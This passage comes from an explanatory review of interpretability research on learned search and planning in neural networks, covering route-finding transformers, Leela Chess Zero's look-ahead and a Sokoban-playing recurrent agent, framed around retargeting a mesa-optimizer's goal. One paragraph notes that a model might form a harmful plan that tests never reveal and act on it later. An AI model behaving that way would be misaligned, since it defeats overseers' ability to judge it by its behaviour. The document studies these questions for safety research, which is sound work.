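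The answer therefore depends largely on whether realistic tasks are more like chess, where the goal is fixed, or road trips, where the destination changes. Today's language models get a different request from every user, which makes their tasks look more like road trips. But retargeting changes the outermost goal, which probably varies least during training. An assistant may search for a recipe one minute and a bug the next, while training rewards it throughout for answers that score well. The arguments from variety and recursion are good reasons to expect flexible subgoals, but weaker reasons to expect the final goal to be equally easy to replace, because shortcuts for a goal that never changes stay useful.

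### Does gradient descent prefer short programs?

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argued against the argument from compactness. Gradient descent is the standard method for adjusting a network's weights during training. The usual measure of compactness is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a result. This measure ignores running time, so by its standard, shuffling a list at random until it is in order is an excellent way to sort it.

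Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and check, and computer time is usually cheap. But Vendrov described training as looking for the best approximate answer from a limited computation, with, say, at most 50 steps in sequence and 100 million multiplications and additions in each. The network uses all of that computation whatever it does, so it gains nothing by running a shorter program, and any calculations it uses to compare options are unavailable for better heuristics.

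Vendrov separately disputed Wentworth's point about the space of weights in the comments on *What's General-Purpose Search*. He reasoned that if so many weights were free to vary, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice they managed a factor of about two before performance fell sharply. He thought that gradient descent finds solutions that generalise because it favours small weights, not short descriptions. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution with half its directions completely free would already be a very large target. He added that the free directions might be combinations of many weights, which people can't simply delete. Bushnaq had preliminary mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions may be closely related, and Vendrov said that a proof would greatly affect his view.

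Vendrov allowed from the start that a network might well learn to search in randomised mazes, where few shortcuts exist. He also thought networks might represent outcomes and steer towards them without searching, as a thermostat does. Evolution may have been a special case, because a small genome has to describe its organism compactly, whereas neural networks have far more weights than they seem to need.

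Within days of reading Wentworth's post, Vendrov partly changed his mind. He now thought that general methods for producing heuristics, such as problem relaxation, were a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation it requires. He still thought the compactness argument was wrong, and he thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly on their own results. Transformers don't do that within a forward pass.

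### A fixed number of layers

A* keeps going until it finds a route, whereas a transformer passes its input through each layer once and then has to produce an output, however hard the problem is. Each layer also has its own weights. Conjecture's *Searching for Search* explains that a network that evaluates options at several stages in a row therefore has to learn the evaluation separately for each stage. This makes search much less compact than it first seemed.

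Two groups trained small transformers on route-finding problems and then studied how the networks worked internally. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, used trees with 16 nodes, in which each node has at most two branches below it. The network received a shuffled list of the connections, the root, and a goal node with no branches below it, and had to output the path from root to goal. After training on 150,000 trees, a network with six layers and 1.2 million weights solved 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones.

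The network works backwards from the goal. Suppose the path is root → A → B → goal. The first layer stores each connection in one place and copies the goal to the position where the network will write its answer. The second layer finds the connection that ends at the goal and copies its other end, B. The third finds A and the fourth finds the root, which identifies A as the next step. With six layers, the network can trace back five connections. To check this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of each layer's attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the output carries only the identity of that node, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

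For longer paths, the network climbs from several other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions it doesn't need for anything else, such as commas, and joins them to the main path in the last layers. Scrambling the stored paths had almost no effect on paths of up to five steps but a large effect on longer ones. As a fallback heuristic, the network prefers a next node that isn't a dead end.

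The goal is an input here, and the same mechanism works for whichever leaf of the tree the researchers choose. But the network does little comparison of alternatives. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), which studies the same task, explains that a node can have several branches below it but only one connection above, so finding a path down from the root requires choices that climbing up from the goal does not. The network's method avoids most of these choices, which makes it a doubtful example of search.

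*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) used harder problems. Its networks received a map of one-way connections, in which a node can have several connections leading in as well as out, and had to name the next node on a route from a start to a goal. The results depended heavily on the training examples. In randomly generated maps, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a six-layer network trained on these maps did badly at longer distances. A network trained on a balanced set, with every distance equally common and the obvious shortcuts removed, was almost perfect on both random and balanced maps.

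To find out how the network worked, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights to see which ones mattered, then used activation patching to see what information those weights depended on. For each node, the network stores a set of other nodes reachable from it. If it has recorded that 3 is reachable from 1 and 5 is reachable from 3, the next layer can add 5 to the set for node 1. It updates all nodes at once. The distance covered can double with each layer, so five layers could in theory cover 32 steps, compared with five if each layer followed only one connection. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work consistent with this, which found that the number of layers needed to tell whether two points are connected grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size.

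Fixed depth therefore limits search less than one might expect, provided that the network can run many computations in parallel. This kind of search is very different from A*, because the network computes what is reachable from every location, including those irrelevant to its goal.

The networks didn't reach the theoretical limit, often merging smaller sets than they could have. One trained on distances of up to 12 steps managed 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Fewer training runs succeeded as the maps grew, and making the networks bigger didn't help. Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training probably won't give future transformers robust search, though they left open that making models much larger or ordering the training examples better might.

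Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this on large language models in *The Depth Ceiling*. Each map is a star, with several branches of equal length leading out from a centre, and the model has to name the first node on the branch that ends at the goal. Nothing near the centre shows which branch is correct, so a model can beat guessing only by tracing the whole branch. Each model was trained on branches of a single length, with no easier problems to learn from first.

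A small transformer trained from scratch learned to trace three steps. GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, after extra training on the task, reached five. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning turned off, reached seven after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Xu and colleagues couldn't train GPT-5.4 on the task, so its real limit may be higher. But they used a lenient standard, counting a length as solved if a model did detectably better than guessing.

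Models trained on six, seven or eight steps never got beyond guessing, while models trained on five could then handle up to eight. These networks can evidently represent a method for eight steps, but training on eight steps alone doesn't find it. A partial method earns no reward in this task, so gradient descent has nothing to improve. Hubinger and colleagues described this problem in 2019 and called it reachability. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach an algorithm that only works once most of it is in place. Saparov's networks did better because their training included easy problems, and the method for one step is also part of the method for ten. Real training data contains many easy problems as well as hard ones, so it may be closer to Saparov's conditions.

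These limits apply to a single forward pass. When a language model writes out its reasoning, its earlier steps become input for later ones, which gives it the kind of loop that Vendrov thought transformers lacked. Xu and colleagues found that models trained to trace the branch backwards in writing solved 20-step problems, the longest they tried, after only 20 training updates. Saparov's small networks still struggled on large maps even when they could write out intermediate steps, but they had no earlier language training and their maps forked in both directions. Recurrent networks have a loop built in, and one has learned to plan in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

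Both small-network studies support part of Wentworth's case, since training did produce compact procedures that work for any goal of the right kind. But the researchers designed the tasks to require such procedures, changed the goal with every example and, in Saparov's case, worked hard to remove the kind of shortcuts that fill ordinary training data. The studies show that gradient descent can find these procedures under such conditions, as Vendrov had already conceded for randomised mazes.

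### A world model is not yet a search

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. This bears on part of the question but may not settle it. The theorem covers agents of any design, however they were trained. It assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely, that the environment's rules don't change, and that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another.

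The proof shows how to extract this knowledge by giving the agent a choice. Suppose we want to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. We tell the agent to step left or right, then pull the lever 100 times. If it stepped left, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it stepped right, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. A competent agent will choose whichever outcome is more likely, so as we increase *k*, it switches from stepping right to stepping left. If the door opens 30 per cent of the time, the agent switches at around *k* = 30, so we can estimate the probability from its choices.

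Let *P* be the true probability of some result and *P̂* the estimate. Let *n* be the greatest number of subgoals that the agent can handle in sequence, and let *δ* measure how far it falls short of the best possible success rate (0 for a perfect agent, 1 for one that always fails). Then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For *P* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. Agents that can manage longer sequences must have more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goal is only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model.

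Later work has relaxed the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires only that the agent do well on average. It also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent distinguishes between states when none of its goals depends on the difference.

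But an agent can have a world model without searching. For example, the 160,000 numbers in the full table for the 20 by 20 grid contain a complete map, because two neighbouring squares have a distance of 1 exactly when there is no wall between them. An agent that uses the table can reach any goal by the shortest route just by looking up the next number at each step. Richens and colleagues likewise write that their theorem proves that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

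The theorem also doesn't show how the network stores its knowledge, because the method uses only the agent's behaviour. The theorem assumes an agent that takes its goal as an input, so it can't be evidence that training produces such agents. It does rule out one version of the sceptical view, in which a general agent relies on reflexes that carry no information about how the world works. A bag of heuristics good enough for every long-range goal would have to contain that information somewhere.

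### Where does search begin?

Some of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov calls a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before choosing one. By that standard, he says, people hardly search at all when they solve problems, since they may consider only a few dozen possibilities. Wentworth counts any process that takes in a goal from a wide class and returns a plan. Vendrov objects that this would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves systems of equations without trying out any answers. Vendrov's original argument is mainly about processes that evaluate many candidates, so it weakens Wentworth's broader claim less than it seems to.

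*Searching for Search* describes the same difficulty for people who want to run experiments. It considers defining optimisation by its effects, as a process that reliably narrows many possible starting points down to a few outcomes. But an image classifier also does this when it turns millions of possible pictures into a single label, and nobody worries that it is planning. Defining optimisation as search excludes the classifier, but the paper could not say exactly what search is. It suggests measuring how far a process narrows the options and asking where the narrowing comes from. Much of it may come before anything resembling search, from good concepts that exclude most of the possibilities. Chess masters, for example, remember real positions far better than novices do because they see familiar groups of pieces as units, and this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random.

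*Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), a reply to that post, is more pessimistic. It starts from researcher Abram Demski's distinction between selection, which generates and evaluates several options, and control, which simply acts, like a thermostat. The reply argues that these are two ends of a continuum, since one could describe a thermostat as searching over two options, "up" and "down". Because a forward pass has a fixed number of steps, a network can only approximate an open-ended search with a series of heuristics, so both ends of the continuum consist of heuristics. The reply arrives at a definition that covers every reasonable kind of search, but concludes that it is too broad to help anyone find a search process.

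I don't think this is fatal to the research. Many useful distinctions have borderline cases, and the difference between looking up a distance and working one out is clear enough on the grid. The reply raises a more serious problem, which is that many processes that count as search have no single overall goal. A network might evaluate options in dozens of places, each by its own standard, so people could find the search and still have nothing to retarget.

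The reply suggests looking instead for smaller steps, such as generating, scoring, comparing or discarding options. These are easier to define than search as a whole, and researchers could watch for them to appear during training. Scoring is probably the most useful to find first, because a goal can affect the choice only by affecting the scores.

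## Do chess-playing networks look ahead?

The route-finding networks in the previous section had to learn something like search because researchers designed the tasks to require it. Chess is a fairer test because people train chess networks to win games, and a player can find a good move either by working out what will happen next or by recognising a familiar pattern, such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others at once. The answers are also easy to check because, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out, a program can list every legal move and a strong chess engine can evaluate any position.

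### Why researchers study Leela

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. Normally, a tree search tries out moves and replies, guided by a network that gives each legal move a probability (the policy) and estimates who will win (the value). Researchers can switch off the tree search and play the move with the highest probability, so that any look-ahead has to happen inside a single forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network alone reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

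Looking ahead would help Leela's network with its training task. The developers trained it on the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network, so in one pass through 15 layers it has to predict which move a search of hundreds of positions would select.

The network is a transformer with about 109 million weights, roughly the size of GPT-2 small. Leela has one position for each of the 64 squares, just as a language model has one for each token, and every square can draw information from every other. The network scores a move using only the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (its target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might also store information about *future* moves on those moves' squares, so they looked there. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on such chess networks, reports that researchers can interpret some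 features only after seeing which squares they respond to.

### Evidence that the network uses a future move

In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela finds the knight sacrifice by looking ahead, it should have some internal representation of the rook's move to h4.

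The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. They discarded puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because heuristics might be enough for those. They also discarded those the full network got wrong, since it might have been following some other line. About 22,500 puzzles remained, many of them sacrifices. The first two moves had the same target square in 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent originally. The results are weaker for puzzles without this pattern, and apply to hard tactical positions, which are a small part of ordinary chess.

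For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly different board, for example by adding or removing a pawn, choosing a change that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing its activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the changed board. This replacement had the largest effect at the changed square in the early layers and at the first move's target square in the last layers. In the middle layers, it had an unusually large effect at the third move's target square, although no piece would land there until the player's next turn.

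In layer 10, patching that square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. Among the roughly 61 squares not already mentioned, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

If a move has probability *p*, its log odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A move with a probability of 50 per cent has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. Subtracting 1.88 from the log odds gives odds of *e*^(−1.88), or about 0.15, and a probability of 0.15 / 1.15, or 13 per cent. Subtracting 0.55 instead would give a probability of 37 per cent. The effect on the probability depends on its starting value. For a move that starts at 90 per cent, subtracting 1.88 lowers the probability to 58 per cent.

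Jenner and colleagues also looked for how this information reaches the first move. One attention head, head 12 in layer 12, had a much larger effect than any other. It often carries information backwards along the line of play, from the third move's target square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, one for every ordered pair of squares, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. Setting only the entry that links these two target squares to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to cut a move's probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had a much smaller effect.

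The researchers found 22 other heads that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, leaving only the connection to the square it came from. The network could still represent the rook's arrival, but these heads could no longer compute the consequences of the rook being there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square, had little effect. Leela therefore appears to use some of the same heads for pieces' current positions and their future ones.

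Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's target square, given the first move's. It was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent when they trained it on a network with random weights. Accuracy was this high partly because Leela had solved every puzzle and each had one clear best line.

These experiments support the first two of the five claims in the first section, that the activations contain information about a later move and that the network uses this information. The evidence for the second claim comes from patching and from cutting attention entries, not from the probe.

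The study didn't show that Leela searches. Jenner and colleagues followed one line in each puzzle and say they didn't test whether the network compares it with others. They also couldn't describe the algorithm or explain why the opponent's reply seemed to matter so little. When the second move had its own target square, patching that square had no comparable effect, although a human player would have to consider the opponent's response. The researchers suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

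### Longer lines and second options

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied both the length of the lines and alternative lines. In many puzzles, the fifth move's target square also affects Leela's choice. The seventh move seems to be near the limit, because patching its target square has only a small effect and a probe finds that square only slightly more often in Leela than in a random network. The paper describes this as looking up to seven moves ahead, but the count includes the opponent's moves and the move about to be played, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth.

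How the network does this varies a lot between positions. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. Head 12 in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the player's next move goes elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When the first three moves all go to different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Head 12 is also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in that layer has a similar role in lines that don't.

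The head tends to respond to the same arrangement of squares whether it involves moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, which suggests that the network reuses a method at different depths. But a large collection of tactical patterns could also produce specialised heads, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

To test whether Leela looks ahead along alternative lines, Cruz needed positions where the network gave two lines substantial probability. Each line's first move had to have a probability of at least 30 per cent, and every later move at least 70 per cent. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the main line couldn't end in checkmate. Of about four million puzzles, 609 qualified.

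If Leela compares two lines of play, disrupting one should make the other more likely. Cruz found that patching the third move's target square in one line often made the other line's first move more likely. Attention head 12 in layer 12 moved information backward within each line, with little sign that it moved information between the lines.

Leela can represent two continuations at once, and each affects its choice of first move, which is partial evidence of search as well as look-ahead. But the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100 per cent, so lowering one move's score raises the other's probability even if the network never compares the two lines. The comparison may happen only at the output, where the move with the higher score is chosen. A better test would make the less favoured line look better and check whether the network switches to it, but Cruz's patches mostly did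 the opposite.

Later work also found that Leela handles its options separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated each layer with thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time, and found the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's top two moves. Of all the features in the two sets combined, only 7 per cent on average appeared in both. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67 per cent on average, but those for the other move by only 2 per cent. The approximation isn't exact, and the two moves might interact through features outside the top 100. Still, the results fit a network that scores the candidate moves in parallel.

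Whether this is search depends on the definition. Scoring several lines by where they lead and choosing the best would count under the broad definition used here. A* also scores each option, but it then uses the scores to decide what to examine next. Nobody has shown that Leela does that within a forward pass, and its 15 layers leave few steps in which to do it. This may be one reason why its accuracy falls as puzzles get longer. Without the tree search, BT4 solves 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7 per cent of mate-in-five puzzles.

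### Right answers that don't reach the output

Even when look-ahead works, it doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the logit lens to the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. This method sends activations from the middle of the network straight to the policy output, skipping the remaining layers, to show which move the network would play if it stopped at that point. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured capturing material, layer 9 favoured a check, and the final output was the correct move, a knight sacrifice.

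In other puzzles, the right move was the favourite at some middle layer but not at the end. The 2026 revision of the paper, using the same kind of filters as Jenner and colleagues, counts 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles are forced checkmates, and 87 per cent have solutions that involve a sacrifice. The solution usually starts with a check or a capture, but in 68 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead.

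The researchers repeated the earlier experiments to test whether look-ahead fails in these positions and the middle layers reach the answer by luck. Patching the third move's target square had a clear effect in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 suitable puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

These tests show that look-ahead is present, but it might not cause the network to rank the right move first. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. They cut the single attention entry that carries information from the third move's target square to the first's. The right move no longer ranked first in 29.9 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 5.8 per cent when they cut the head's strongest other entry instead. Cutting the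 corresponding entry in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These are minimum estimates, because the information can travel by other routes. In the remaining puzzles, heuristics alone may have found the answer.

The change of mind usually comes very late. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move is still ahead after the last attention step, which leaves only the final block of ordinary neurons. To see what the late layers favour, the researchers used measures that people had written by hand for the engine Stockfish, such as the safety of the king. For each layer *ℓ* and each measure *c*, they calculated

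Δ*c*(*ℓ*) = Σ *π*(*m*) · Δ*c*(*m*),

summing over the legal moves *m*, where *π*(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to a move and Δ*c*(*m*) is how much the move would change the measure. The result is the average change that the layer's choices would produce. Early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues call these preferences "safety priors", meaning a tendency towards cautious chess.

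They then used steering to test whether caution was the cause. They used ordinary game positions to calculate a direction in activation space that reduces the weight given to the opponent's threats. Adding this direction at the second-to-last layer recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The researchers had chosen the strength and layer using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where steering raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.5 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles in that set that it had failed without steering, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

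This is good evidence that caution causes many of the failures, but steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the second set that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than recover answers the network had already found. Puzzles also tend to reward aggression, so steering towards it should help somewhat whatever causes the failures. The researchers tested whether their measures simply picked out captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this explained only part of the effect. Steering in random directions helped much less.

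Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in BT4. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the queen move's probability to 91.7 per cent. Deleting the feature that marks the pawn, without changing the board, had almost the same effect. The researchers traced the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence.

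The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause. Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that produces Leela's training targets on all the forgotten puzzles. On average, it gave 93 per cent of its visits to the right move, and ranked that move first in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have received the right answer. More likely, caution usually works in ordinary games, and the network learned to apply it too widely. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, but caution here may be only a heuristic, and there is no evidence that the network represents it as a goal.

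### What this means for retargeting

The forgotten puzzles illustrate what retargeting a network's search would leave unchanged. If researchers pointed Leela's look-ahead at a new target, the late layers would keep the preferences they learned in training. In thousands of puzzles, those preferences already outweigh a correct calculation, even though both developed in a network trained to win. The preferences and the look-ahead would probably conflict more often if the look-ahead had a different goal.

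Removing the late layers would be a poor solution, because they contribute a lot to the network's playing strength. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers. Leaving out only the last layer lowered the rating from 2268 to 1670, although part of the drop may come from feeding the output head activations it wasn't trained on. Researchers who wanted to retarget such a network would have to change these preferences too, or at least check that the output follows the result of the search.

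The same finding makes it harder to judge a network by its behaviour. A model might work out a plan that never shows up in tests because some habit overrides it, then carry it out when the habit is weaker. Finding a harmful plan inside a model also wouldn't prove that the model will act on it. An overseer would want to know both what plan the search produces and what else affects the decision.

Researchers have also found no sign yet of a separate goal in Leela that they could replace. The head that specialises in lines ending in checkmate may be one of the shortcuts that Shah expected in a search whose goal never changes. If someone wanted Leela to keep as many pawns as possible, that head might still pass back information about checkmates. The steering experiment changed how much one consideration counted, but it did not give the network a new goal.

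Leela's outer tree search, which people wrote, does better on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues switched it back on, it found the right move in 53.7 per cent of them after examining up to 8 positions, and in 99.1 per cent after up to 2,048. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, *P* is the probability from the policy, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the move, *N* is the total for all moves from that position, and *c* controls how much the search explores. The network's cautious policy gives the right move a low *P*, so the search takes longer to try it. But *N* grows as the search tries other moves, so it eventually tries the right one. The good results then raise that move's *Q*, and the search keeps returning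 to it.

This is a point in favour of Byrnes's version of retargeting, in which programmers build the search themselves and can therefore ensure that it determines the final move. But only part of Leela's goal is written in the program. The search scores checkmates and draws by the rules of chess and gets every other value from the network. To give Leela a new goal, the developers would have to rewrite the rules for scoring a finished game and train a new value estimate.

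## Does an agent trained on box-pushing puzzles plan?

Leela's network chooses a move in a single pass through its layers, whereas a recurrent network can run the same layers many times. Among recurrent networks, researchers have studied planning most closely in one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. They have found its plans, changed them, and worked out much of the procedure that produces them.

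### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push one box at a time but can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The levels in this research have four boxes and four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. The player sees the whole board, and nothing happens by chance.

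Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent on 900,000 of these levels. It received a reward for each box it put on a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. Programs that plan usually contain a model of the environment, which predicts what each action will do, and a search procedure written by people, such as Leela's tree search. This agent has neither, so researchers call it model-free. It is known as the DRC, after its Deep Repeated ConvLSTM architecture.

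The DRC has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each pass is called a tick. A layer stores its results in 32 channels, which are grids with one number for every square of the board. To update the numbers for a square, the layer mainly combines numbers from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The channels keep their values between moves, so the network can continue a calculation it started earlier.

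After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of levels it had not trained on. Three networks whose designers had built in some of the structure of a planning algorithm solved 84, 57 and 56 per cent. The DRC also coped with levels containing seven boxes, although it had trained only on levels with four.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They reasoned that an agent that plans should handle new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think. To test whether extra time helped, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This improved its results by about 5 per cent on medium-difficulty levels, which a simpler version of the agent had failed ten times in a row.

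### What the agent does with extra time

The research organisation FAR AI later trained its own copy of the agent and released it for others to study. Its post *Pacing Outside the Box* described the DRC as a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on an objective it represents internally. One commenter asked what ruled out the possibility that extra ticks only let the network extract more complicated features from the picture of the board, as a deeper network would, without searching for anything.

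The first experiments on the copy didn't settle this, but they showed that the agent uses the time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, mostly by preventing hasty moves. In levels it could solve only with the extra steps, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

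The agent also learned on its own to gain time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent made the same moves as before for at least the next 30 steps in 60 per cent of levels. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking. As that penalty shrank, these agents did more of their waiting by standing still.

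### A plan made of arrows

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself inside a DRC. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

The researchers guessed that the network might store its plan square by square, so they trained probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. For boxes that the agent would push to the right, the probe on the second layer scored 0.92 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A probe given only what was on the square scored 0.31.

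Together, the probes' predictions form a map of arrows that usually lead from each box to a target. The plan does not seem to be a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead. Even with access to a whole layer, these probes did only modestly better than probes that read the board directly.

The arrows matched the agent's later moves more and more closely over five steps of enforced waiting, which gave the network 15 ticks. In levels designed to show how routes formed, they grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. Sometimes the network first drew a short route through a corridor where the agent could not get behind the box, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In other levels, it drew routes from two boxes to the same target, then redirected one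 of the routes. When the researchers put a new wall across a planned route, the network drew another route around it. It adapted less reliably when they removed a wall, sometimes keeping the old route even though a shorter one had opened up.

Another of their tests addresses the commenter's question. A box sits beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and there is another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target is the obvious first move, but it seals the corridor. To detect this problem, the network has to relate what is at the far end to what is at the mouth. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor had length 2, but it needed two steps of waiting to reach that rate at length 10 and three at length 14. As the agent waited, the arrows extended back from the far end, and the plan for the near box changed once they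 reached the mouth. General feature extraction might also take longer on harder levels, but it would give no reason to expect this particular sequence.

### Making the agent take the longer route

To find out whether the network uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the direction in activation space that a probe had learned for "never" at the squares along the short route. They also added the direction for an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

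In the last layer, this worked in 98.8 per cent of the walking levels and 80.6 per cent of the box levels. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. The random results for walking varied greatly between sets of vectors, so the box levels give the more reliable comparison. Interventions could also help the agent. Without extra time, it solved none of 200 levels with a corridor it could easily seal, but adding suitable arrows let it solve many immediately.

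These levels were simple and handmade. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on standard hard levels, trying to change the direction of a single push, and succeeded in 49.3 per cent of cases on average. Attempts often failed when the new direction would have trapped the box against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. The plan therefore affects what the agent does on hard levels too, but inserting an arrow doesn't always change its behaviour.

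### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, revised 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out how the network represents its plan. They inspected all 96 channels by eye and found they could read the plan without a probe. A large value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box to the right when the box reaches that square. The researchers call these path channels and counted 59, including some for the agent's own movements and some that combine several directions. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

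Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two squares right to reach its target, and the way is clear. The network finds a route as follows:

1. It recognises the box and the target in the picture and writes the first arrows next to them. Those near the box lead away from it, and those near the target lead towards it.
2. It extends the arrows. One set of weights copies an arrow to the next square in the direction it points, which lengthens the route from the box. Another set copies arrows the opposite way, which lengthens the route back from the target. Weaker weights start a new arrow at a right angle, so a route normally continues straight until something stops it.
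3. It writes negative numbers at walls and other places where a route can't continue. The same weights that extend arrows also spread these negative numbers back along the route, which erases a dead end and gives another branch a chance to grow.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, each reduces the other until only the stronger remains. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.
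5. It copies the surviving box route into the channels for the agent's own movements, adds a path for the agent to reach the box, and reads off the next step.

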